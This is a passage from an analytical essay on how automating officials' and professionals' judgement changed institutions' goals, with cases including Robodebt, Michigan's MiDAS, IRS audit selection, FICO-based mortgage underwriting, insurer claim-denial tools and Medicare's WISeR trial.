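Piliavin and Gross (1977), in *The Effects of Separation of Services and Income Maintenance on AFDC Recipients*, followed 145 mothers for up to a year, all of them new to AFDC in the area. Some had one social worker for both the grant and any other help, as before the 1972 reform. The rest had a technician for the grant and a social worker only for other help. The experiment also varied whether the social worker visited every two months or waited for the mother to call.

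| | One worker for both | Grant and services separated |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with new financial problems (adjusted monthly rate) | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| "How concerned was your service worker?" (1 to 4) | 3.55 | 3.08 |
| "How helpful was your service worker?" (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 2.80 |

The difference in financial requests is very unlikely to be chance, and the difference in perceived concern probably isn't either. The result for helpfulness is borderline. The request rates are on a mathematically transformed scale, so requests didn't necessarily fall by exactly 46%. Separately, regular visits roughly doubled the adjusted rate of requests about non-financial problems. Mothers in all groups had much the same opinion of the welfare department as a whole.

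A change in the social workers or the rules can't explain the results, because each social worker had families under every arrangement, and the law and political climate were the same for all the families. Piliavin and Gross suggest that mothers with two workers didn't feel able to raise money problems with either, because the technician seemed to be there only to check eligibility and the social worker seemed to have no role in the grant.

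One weakness is that a single technician handled all the separated cases, so that person's manner may explain some of the difference. The mothers were also younger and much more often white than AFDC recipients nationally, and the agency paid its workers overtime to give them good service. But the experiment suggests that part of what changed in the 1970s would have changed even if states had put a qualified social worker in every post. Dividing a job can lose something that exists only when one person does both halves, and an agency runs the same risk when it gives half of a job to software.

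*Impact of Separation on Community Social Service Utilization* (McDonald and Piliavin, 1981) found that mothers in the separated group went to more outside agencies for help, so their fewer requests were not a clear sign of independence. They had used about 10% of the 27 agencies on a list, compared with 6% in the other group, a difference of roughly one agency per person in a sample of only 66 mothers. These agencies mostly dealt with non-financial problems, so they were a poor substitute for the help with money that the mothers had stopped requesting. Some of the mothers had also received a booklet from the researchers describing the available services and their right to use them, but it made no measurable difference.

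## What happened when software took over officials' decisions?

The welfare clerks of the 1970s had less freedom than the social workers before them, but they still decided each case. A Dutch ministry was already moving such decisions from its staff to a computer, a process that took about thirty years. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the change in the Dutch systems for student grants and traffic fines.

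### From officials to designers

In the early 1960s, officials decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant. They often knew the students, and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave women less money, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. The head of the department sometimes refused students he had seen arriving by car.

The first computers, in the mid-1960s, only stored information and printed decisions. But automating one step forced the department to standardise the step before it. To print letters from templates, it needed a fixed list of possible decisions. That list required standard criteria, which determined the questions to ask. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. A 1986 law then set out the whole assessment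 in detail. Clerks typed in the students' forms, and a person considered a case only if the student objected. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, so the clerks' jobs began to disappear too.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Supports the official | Leads the assessment | Decides |
| People's part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
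| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion in applying the law | Ample | Little | None |

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter, so a police officer could let a driver off with a warning and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. A new law then made speeding punishable by a fixed administrative fine, and a missing sign no longer made any difference. Cameras recorded the offence and a central agency's computer sent the bill.

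The computer probably brought the operative goal of the grants system closer, in one respect, to the formal goal of opening higher education to students without money, because decisions no longer depended on whether an official looked out of the window and saw that a student had a car. But by the mid-1990s the agency's own managers thought it had become so absorbed in processing forms that it had lost sight of the students, an outcome nobody had chosen. Bovens and Zouridis call the transformation "insidious" because ministers and politicians approved each change in the rules and each investment in computers without ever openly debating whether they wanted the result. This is close to the role-by-role replacement described in earlier sections, but the evidence is only two cases from one country, and Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that handle thousands of routine cases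 under fairly precise laws.

Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson studied comparable agencies and found that decisions followed the law much better when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. If that holds generally, partial automation is the most dangerous stage, and an agency that replaces its staff one role at a time will spend years in it.

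*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) returned to the subject with newer Dutch cases. In 2014 a computer made 77% of the decisions on new child benefit claims, in a scheme with just under two million claimants. Computers also settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Van Eck had found that even the agencies' IT experts could not isolate the decision rules, because programmers had been adding to the old software for years. In some systems, staff could not delete a wrong decision once the software had recorded it as a code. They could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

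Discretion had meanwhile moved further from the law. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and proposed changes to the software. They had no formal power, since a minister or senior manager still had to approve each proposal, but in practice they steered much of the software's development. Zouridis and his co-authors also credit the new systems with faster and more equal treatment, free of individual officials' prejudices.

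The Dutch agencies mostly went about this quietly. Four later cases caused more trouble.

| Case | Period | What staff stopped doing | Who exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015–2019 | Checking with employers before claiming a debt | Recipients, journalists and, in the end, the courts |
| MiDAS, Michigan | 2013–2015 | Deciding whether a claimant had committed fraud | Claimants, lawyers and auditors |
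| Tax audits, United States | Mainly tax year 2014 | Choosing which low-income returns to audit | Researchers with access to tax records |
| Social assistance, Sweden | From 2017 | Deciding routine applications | Caseworkers and journalists |

### Robodebt

Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the earnings recipients declared with the annual figures employers gave the tax office. Compliance officers reviewed the files where the two differed most, about 20,000 a year. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

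The scheme later known as Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by treating the tax office's figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it. If someone didn't reply, or just confirmed the annual total, software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, calculated a debt, and could add a 10% penalty. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces long passages from the public inquiry's report on the scheme.

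Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year and properly claimed benefits for the other 13, when she earned nothing. Averaging her $26,000 over the year gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden earnings while she was on benefits.

In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected most recipients to end up with averaged debts. By late January 2017 about 99,000 people had averaged debts, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

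This is the clearest of the four cases of a changed operative goal. The Social Security Act still tied benefits to actual fortnightly income so that people would get help when they needed it. The inquiry concluded that the scheme subverted this rationale. The case resembles conversion, except that the new use of the old law was illegal.

The software, however, did not change the goal. The new rule did the damage whether people or machines applied it. When the department tried the scheme in 2015 with staff instead of the automated system, they already used the tax office's figures to raise a debt if a recipient didn't respond. Later, when the online system failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries, and the averaging continued. Automation increased the scale from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week, and the promised savings depended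 on keeping staff out of the process.

The government chose to do this to save money. It expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015 ministers were told in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

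The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled officials of the other department while they were preparing that proposal. Another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by four others, including Scott Morrison, who had authorised work on the plan as minister and later became prime minister, but corrupt conduct is a much narrower question than responsibility for the scheme. So the leaders chose the savings, some officials concealed how they would be achieved, and Cabinet approved a measure that was wrongly described in the papers it received.

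A separate taskforce supported 16 inquiries into whether officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, and its final report appears in the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024). According to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024), the taskforce found that no single person was accountable for the scheme and that a chain of individual failures had produced it. Senior leaders were intimidating and had created a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks.

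Some staff raised objections anyway. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations in 2014 about putting the robodebt plan forward untested. Other public servants said they felt silenced, and some left. This counts against the hope that staff will protect an institution's goal as long as they keep their jobs, because the department still employed these people and their objections changed nothing.

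Outsiders took a long time to stop the scheme too. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Ombudsman investigated and reported that April that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report in reply to critics. Members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly set aside debts based on averaging. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, much as American welfare agencies had taught their frontline workers to do. The rulings were easier to ignore because the tribunal did not publish them. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked for a final version. The government gave way only in November 2019, after two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the government's Solicitor-General had advised that averaging alone could not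 prove a debt.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency wanted software that would decide as many parts of a claim as possible without staff, according to a federal appeals court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a lawsuit over the resulting system. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) opened to claimants in October 2013. When it flagged a case, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers, or failure to return the form, led to a finding of fraud.

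Even a minor discrepancy in the data could set this off, and the claimant had ten days to respond, according to an advocacy group cited in Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Some of the claims were six or more years old, and many letters went to old addresses, according to *Automated Stategraft* by Kohl, a law professor who represented claimants. The penalty was four times the benefits in question, on top of repayment, so someone who had received $10,000 could owe $50,000 before interest.

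The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 of these fraud findings, none of which claimants had appealed, and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

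Together that is about 70%. Most accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). Kohl applies that rate to more than 60,000 findings, but the state's later and much larger count doesn't support doing so.

Human checks may not explain the whole difference between 85% and 44%, because the system sent only some cases to an investigator, and those cases may have differed from the rest from the start. Even 44% is a terrible result. Investigators who began with a computer's suspicion of fraud wrongly confirmed it in thousands of cases, which fits the Dutch finding about half-automated decisions.

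Much of this was ordinary error. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records indicating that a major fault in importing data often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed. Averaging caused errors here too. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the cases with some staff involvement that the agency had reviewed by May 2017, and attributes 72% of the reversals among them to spreading an employer's quarterly wage figure over every week.

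In most of the reversals across the full review, though, claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. Fraud requires intent, which software cannot observe, so the designers used proxies such as an unreturned form. In doing so, they were deciding what the law meant, even if nobody described it that way.

It is harder to say whether the agency had acquired a new goal. It had reasons to welcome the money. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (Ford School 2024), and its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, according to Kohl. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that his advice went "unheeded". But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises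 LLC* that the record doesn't show which director he told. Another manager testified that he and Geskey had looked into a supposed tendency to treat all overpayments as fraud and found none.

Accounts also differ on how it ended. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director from April 2014, testified that she had the automatic decisions switched off around August 2015 because staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. Kohl quotes the vendor as saying that officials asked to turn it off only once the newspapers had made it "a big enough issue". If the director is right, the remaining staff's warnings got the automatic decisions stopped, though it took nearly two years. The month after the switch-off, she was still arguing with the US Department of Labor, which had told her that an automated system may not make findings of fraud.

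On this evidence, MiDAS began as a bad proxy that relied on faulty data. The closest sign of goal change is that the agency let it run for 22 months while collecting the penalties, but that could have been inattention. The share of Michigan's unemployed who qualified for benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019, according to Bridge Michigan, but this shouldn't be counted as evidence of goal change, because elected politicians had openly narrowed the programme with eligibility restrictions that the governor signed into law two years before MiDAS started.

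Claimants and their lawyers did the most to expose the errors. In 2016 the state's Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings survived an appeal and that many people had never received a notice (Michigan Public, 2016). The courts helped them less. The district judge contrasted MiDAS with the older system, which had sent claimants adequate notices and questions, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. But the appeals court granted two supervisors immunity because no earlier case clearly prohibited what they had done to the four remaining plaintiffs, each of whom could have appealed before the state took any money. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

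### Which tax cheats should a computer look for?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, uses software to choose many of the returns it audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025), Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The range is wide partly because the IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and addresses. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers that can exceed the tax they owe.

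The researchers then used data from random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. If the software had looked for the largest total of underpaid tax among these claimants, it would not have selected Black claimants at a higher rate. The disparity came largely from the decision to look specifically for wrongly claimed credits.

Two invented tax returns show how much that decision matters. One taxpayer claims a child who doesn't qualify and receives $3,000 too much in credit. Another hides business income and underpays by a total of $4,000, including $500 in excess credit. Two programs that enforce the same tax code, both with perfect accuracy, can still choose different taxpayers to audit. A program that ranks returns by wrongly claimed credit audits the first taxpayer, while one that ranks them by total underpayment audits the second.

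Somebody chose the IRS software's target, whereas MiDAS's missing data was an error. The choice had respectable reasons, since Congress had pressed the IRS to reduce improper payments of credits and the agency can check a child's eligibility cheaply by post. Nothing suggests that anyone intended the racial disparity. The disparity is also hard to call a change of goal, because the study compares the existing software with alternatives and not with the people who once picked returns by hand, who may have been no fairer.

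Researchers discovered the disparity because they had access to confidential tax records. No individual taxpayer could have discovered it, since an audit letter looks the same whoever receives it. In 2023 the head of the IRS accepted that the agency's own early work supported the finding and announced changes to these audits. The correction was quick compared with the other cases, and it required only a change of target.

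### When Swedish caseworkers resigned

Swedish municipalities pay social assistance to people who have no other means of support. In 2017 Trelleborg, a small town in the south, became the first to let software decide routine applications. It had already moved social assistance into its labour market department to get people into work. The number of caseworkers handling applications reportedly fell from eleven to three.

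Agneta Ranerup and Helle Zinner Henriksen interviewed politicians and professionals there for *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making* (2019). They found that automation had cut costs, increased efficiency and, in some respects, improved accountability. They also found tension between professional knowledge and automated treatment, and between citizens' trust and the system's lack of transparency. It took a court ruling to establish that the public had a right to see the program's code.

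When Kungsbacka, a municipality on the west coast, set out to copy the model, 12 of its 16 caseworkers reportedly resigned. That many resignations suggest strong objections, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the caseworkers believed poor families would get worse decisions or disliked what was left of the job.

In Trelleborg the leaders chose openly, and the emphasis on work came from a reorganisation before the software arrived. There is no count of wrongful refusals before and after automation, so nobody can say whether eligible people lost money. The Swedish cases are much better evidence of how caseworkers and managers felt about automation than of how it affected an operative goal.

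### Officials who kept some control

Other research complicates the impression from these cases that officials lose their influence once a computer arrives. For *Automation and discretion* (2023), Noortje de Boer and Nadine Raaphorst surveyed 549 Dutch inspectors. Those whose work was more automated felt they had less discretion, as Bovens and Zouridis would expect, and also reported a different style of enforcement. But the loss of discretion did not explain the difference in style, which casts doubt on the assumption that software changes an agency's behaviour by taking away its officials' freedom to choose. The survey relies on the inspectors' own descriptions, so it can't show how they treated the businesses they visited.

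The legal scholar Jennifer Raso studied welfare caseworkers in Ontario who had to use new case-management software. In *Displacement as Regulation* (2017), she describes how, when the program was going to produce a decision they thought was wrong, they learned to change what they entered until it produced the one they thought was right. Such a decision looks automated from the outside, although a caseworker has made it.

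Zouridis and colleagues report similar findings from the Netherlands, where inspectors behaved strategically to protect their freedom, and where one study concluded that IT had hidden discretion more than it had moved it. They accept that officials who enter data into a system can still control what goes in. But managers can't supervise influence they can't see, and a caseworker could use it to act on a prejudice as well as to show mercy. Staff also lose this influence when they no longer enter the data. Dutch students now fill in their own forms, and Robodebt's designers left the compliance division's phone number off their letters so that people would have to respond online.

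Australia's employment services went through several of these stages. Private providers deliver most of them under contract, and their staff long used a standard questionnaire and software to sort jobseekers into categories. According to research by Greg Marston, cited by Zouridis and colleagues, combining outsourcing with automated classification made income support less individual but also helped to combat long-term unemployment. The government later moved many jobseekers to an entirely online service. In *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (2022), Mark Considine and colleagues expected this to make decisions more consistent and lower costs, but to work badly for people with complicated lives. They were assessing a plan and did not measure its effects.

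In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman made a more concrete finding about the same services. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 so that officials could, but no longer had to, cancel the payments of jobseekers who failed to meet their obligations, but the automated process kept cancelling them. The Ombudsman found that the government had cancelled 964 people's payments without the consideration that the law now required. This is almost drift in reverse, because parliament had updated the rule but the code still applied the old one. The old policy could continue without anyone wanting it to. The problem may have taken more than three years to come out because it affected far fewer people than Robodebt.

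### The cases nobody investigates

Robodebt has had a royal commission, an anti-corruption inquiry and 16 conduct inquiries. MiDAS and the algorithm that cut home-care hours in Arkansas each led to years of litigation. A system that pays the right people on time gets no inquiry. The Dutch child benefit system made most of its decisions by computer for years, and few people outside the country have heard of it. Researchers who study automation through its scandals will therefore find that it goes badly, whatever the true failure rate.

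However, a system that causes no scandal has not necessarily succeeded. Robodebt and MiDAS both sent people demands for money, which people notice and can take to a lawyer or a newspaper. Someone who never learns that she could have claimed a benefit will not know to complain. Taxpayers affected by the audit disparity could not see it, and most of the jobseekers affected by the faulty cancellations in Australia could not tell that the decisions were unlawful. Judging automation by its scandals probably overstates how often it does serious damage, while overlooking the slower and less visible changes that matter most for an institution's operative goal.

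A fairer test would require choosing the agencies before anyone knew how automation had turned out, and re-examining decisions from before and after it. The Michigan review comes closest, because it re-examined tens of thousands of findings that nobody had appealed. But it covered only fraud accusations made after the software arrived, so it can't show how often investigators were wrong in 2012.

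## What happens in firms that automate professional judgement?

The owners of a firm may change its goal whenever they like, whereas the staff of a public agency have no right to replace the goal a legislature gave it. A bank that stops lending to home buyers and sells insurance instead has done nothing wrong. But firms also have duties that their owners did not create. A loan officer should lend prudently, and a doctor who reviews claims for an insurer should ask whether the patient needs the treatment. Some of these duties appear in contracts or statutes. Others are mostly professional habit, and may last only as long as professionals do the work.

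### From refusing bad loans to pricing them

American mortgage lenders automated much of their judgement in the 1990s. Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, traced the steps through trade journals, official documents and interviews, mostly with people who had worked at Fair Isaac, the company that developed the FICO credit score.

The central companies were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought mortgages from lenders and bundled many of them into securities for investors. Both had private shareholders and a federal charter to make mortgages more widely available. They bought only loans that met the definition of "safe" in their thick rulebooks. Underwriters, the employees who approve or refuse loans, applied those rules to each borrower. Poon calls this control by screening, because it separated applicants a lender should accept from those it should turn away.

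The underwriters were less prudent than this makes them sound. Lenders interpreted the rules differently, and brokers who earned commission could alter an applicant's credit report before the underwriter saw it. Fannie and Freddie kept adding rules to stop them. One of Poon's interviewees recalled that eventually nobody who followed the rules exactly could have made a loan.

The first automated systems tried to reproduce human underwriters' decisions. They were fast and consistent but not especially good at predicting who would default, and statistical models overtook them. Freddie Mac released an automated underwriting system, Loan Prospector, in February 1995. That July it asked lenders to add credit scores to their usual review and use them to direct the closest scrutiny to applicants with poor scores, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*.

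Freddie treated a FICO score of 660 as a soft minimum for a prime loan. In its data, borrowers below 620 were 18 times as likely to enter foreclosure as those above 660. The San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* records that Freddie also discouraged lenders from rejecting people on the score alone. Fannie adopted the same threshold by October. Industry insiders told Poon that Fannie had little choice, because lenders were sending it the loans that Freddie had refused. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* took the view that lenders soon had no real choice either.

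The score then spread to firms that Fannie and Freddie did not control. Standard & Poor's, which rates securities for investors, built it into its own software and tested other companies' underwriting programs against it. In 1998, about half of prime mortgages and 30% of other mortgages had a credit score in their data file, and by 2003 virtually all mortgages did.

A score ranks all applicants, whereas a rulebook only accepts or rejects them, so a lender that uses scores can charge risky borrowers more instead of refusing them. Suppose 100 people with low scores each want to borrow $100,000, and 12 of them will default, costing the lender $50,000 each. A lender that only screens applicants would reject all 100. To cover the $600,000 in losses, a lender that prices the risk charges the other 88 about $6,800 extra each over the life of the loan. It breaks even and treats the 12 foreclosures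 as an expected cost of doing business, while 88 people have homes they would not otherwise have had.

Specialist lenders developed this approach with hundreds of price levels, and one of them, First Franklin, used the slogan "Score it, price it, close it". Private firms' share of new mortgage securities rose from 24% in 2003 to 57% in the first half of 2006. Their quarterly issue of subprime securities, which bundle the riskier loans, grew from $37 billion in early 2003 to $114 billion three years later. When the market collapsed, Fannie and Freddie held about $170 billion of these securities, backed by loans they would not have approved themselves.

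Nobody at Freddie seems to have intended this. Poon finds that Freddie adopted the score to make screening stricter and more uniform. Fannie and Freddie also kept using the same score for screening for years while other firms used it to set prices, so the technology allowed the change but didn't force it. The lenders also needed someone to take on the risk. Bhide (2017) argues that American rules pushed lenders towards credit scores, and that relying on scores made it possible to sell the loans. Poon doesn't measure how much the scores contributed compared with cheap credit and rising house prices, which were at least as important in most accounts of the crisis.

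The history does show how a professional duty can disappear as a side effect. When a bank kept a loan until it was paid off, refusing someone who was likely to default protected the bank and, usually, the borrower. Charging riskier borrowers more and reselling the loans separated those interests. If 24 of the 100 borrowers had defaulted instead of 12, the extra charges would have fallen about $680,000 short, but if the lender had already sold the loans, investors would have borne the loss. The FICO score also excludes income and occupation, so it cannot show whether a borrower can afford a particular house. Someone still had to check that, and a lender planning to sell the loan had less reason to do so.

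Manual underwriting also harmed people. Cautious underwriters wrongly refused some applicants, and this harm was harder to notice because those applicants went on renting. *Automated Underwriting*, a paper from Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies, found evidence consistent with the view that the new systems improved access to mortgages for low- and moderate-income households.

### Who decides that a patient needs care?

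Health insurers promise to pay for necessary treatment, and clinicians have traditionally judged what is necessary. Two large American insurers are in court over whether software has taken over that judgement.

Cigna's PxDx program compares the procedure on a bill with the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it, and marks mismatches for refusal. California law requires an individual examination of such claims. Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs allege Cigna rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without one. ProPublica, which revealed the practice in 2023, found that Cigna's doctors had signed refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna has said that PxDx is simple sorting software for inexpensive tests. It has also said that nobody goes without care, because the review happens after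 treatment, although a refusal may still leave the patient with the bill.

The judge rejected some of the claims but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. In August 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. So no court has yet decided whether the doctors' signatures amounted to a review.

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's Medicare insurance. A UnitedHealth subsidiary used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say the company used these estimates to cut off payment, even though its plan documents promised that clinicians would decide. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and that it bases decisions on Medicare's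 criteria.

The case depends heavily on the wording of those documents. The court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let claims for breach of the plan's terms go ahead, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the plaintiffs could demand wide disclosure about the tool because their claims concerned whether the insurer had kept a contractual promise. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The insurer's written duty was therefore enforceable, at least enough to get the records. If clinicians had made these decisions only by custom, the patients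 might have had nothing to sue over.

The latest ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, favoured UnitedHealth by letting it add a defence more than a year after the deadline. The defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. Hilton's *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors* (2026) reports that, in a separate case in July, a federal appeals court held that federal law barred a state-law suit over how UnitedHealthcare markets these plans.

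The best-known figure from the UnitedHealth complaint is that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. So out of 1,000 refusals, patients appeal about two and will probably win both. We can infer almost nothing about the other 998 from this, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

Somewhat better evidence comes from a US Senate subcommittee, which reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. Insurers had relaxed their checks early in the pandemic, so starting from 2020 makes the increase look larger. The figures also don't show how many of the additional refusals were wrong.

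### Medicare pays companies to find waste

Traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, has rarely made doctors ask permission before treating patients. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Six private companies use AI and other tools to review doctors' requests for approval. Doctors can skip the request, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

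This is layering, since the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has added a review without changing the coverage rules. The way the companies are paid is new. Hanson (2026) notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Medicare pays its regular claims contractors the cost of their reviews, but pays the WISeR companies a share of what it saves.

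CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases a company's payment for a refused request on the average Medicare spending on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says the companies can get up to 20% of the savings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*.

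Suppose the regional average is $2,000 and a company ends up with 10% of it. The company earns $200 if it refuses a request and the refusal stands, but nothing if it approves the request, the doctor resubmits successfully or the patient wins an appeal. If 40% of its wrongful refusals are overturned, it can expect $120 from each one, minus the cost of any further reviews. Its income from wrongful refusals therefore depends on how often doctors and patients give up.

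CMS requires a licensed clinician to confirm every refusal and lets doctors resubmit as often as they like. The company pays for those extra reviews but can earn only one payment per patient for each service. CMS also audits decisions and can cut a company's pay or remove it from the trial. These safeguards make careless refusals less profitable, but companies earn nothing for a correct approval. The safeguards also rely on the clinicians' independence, which EFF doubts because AI recommendations often influence the people who review them.

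The first results are poor, though mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. EFF sued for CMS's records, and Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, concluded from the first 1,000 pages that WISeR had caused widespread delays and denials and led to reports of harm to patients. Hanson describes letters from a second batch, in which CMS confronted four of the six companies during the first three months. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit for a first decision was three days. Ohio's online portal missed its opening date and then its extended deadline. In Washington, CMS asked about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether the contractor was following its guidance.

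Sixteen Washington hospitals said in April that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two weeks. In Arizona, doctors who had received approval were refused payment because of a billing mismatch, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start. That is a plausible reason for a portal not opening, but it doesn't explain an odd pattern of denials.

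Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, reports 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days. The number of denials cannot show whether the reviewers have become too strict, since some of those treatments may well have been useless or fraudulent. In June, members of Congress asked CMS for each state's figures on approvals, denials, waiting times and appeals (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Those figures would not show how many denials were wrong, but CMS's audits could, if CMS publishes them and draws the cases at random.

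It will also be hard to credit any savings to the companies. Skin substitutes account for most of the spending on WISeR services, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* attributes much of the growth in that spending to rising prices, which prior authorization doesn't affect. On the day WISeR began, CMS separately capped what it pays for skin substitutes. According to Think Global Health, the cap is expected to cut spending on them by 90%.

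GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) held that CMS should have sent Congress the notice creating WISeR, because the notice substantially affects patients and providers. GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the notice. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the trial, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December.

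### Can customers put it right?

Firms sometimes reverse course without a court or legislature forcing them to. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. The reversal was only partial, because Klarna kept the AI for most enquiries, and this account comes from the company.

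In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The employees' union disputed this and said calls were increasing. Under pressure from staff, the bank apologised and reversed the cuts the next month.

Someone who gets a useless answer from a chatbot knows it within minutes and can complain or go elsewhere. The professional duties in the earlier cases protect people from harms that are harder to notice.

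| Harm | Why the customer may miss it | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer refuses care that was necessary | Few patients can judge medical need | A clinician who reviews a sample of refusals |
| A lender approves a loan that will probably fail | The trouble starts years later | A regulator with repayment records |
| A firm treats one group worse than another | Each customer sees only their own case | A researcher with many customers' records |
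| Investors or taxpayers bear the loss | The customer got what they wanted | Whoever pays, if they can trace the cause |

Customers who see the harm sometimes can't do much about it. A Medicare patient in Ohio cannot choose a different WISeR reviewer, and a sick person can rarely change insurer during treatment. Markets are therefore likely to correct bad service much sooner than bad judgement. Competition can even spread bad judgement, as it did when lenders that priced risk took business from lenders that refused it.

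### The production web

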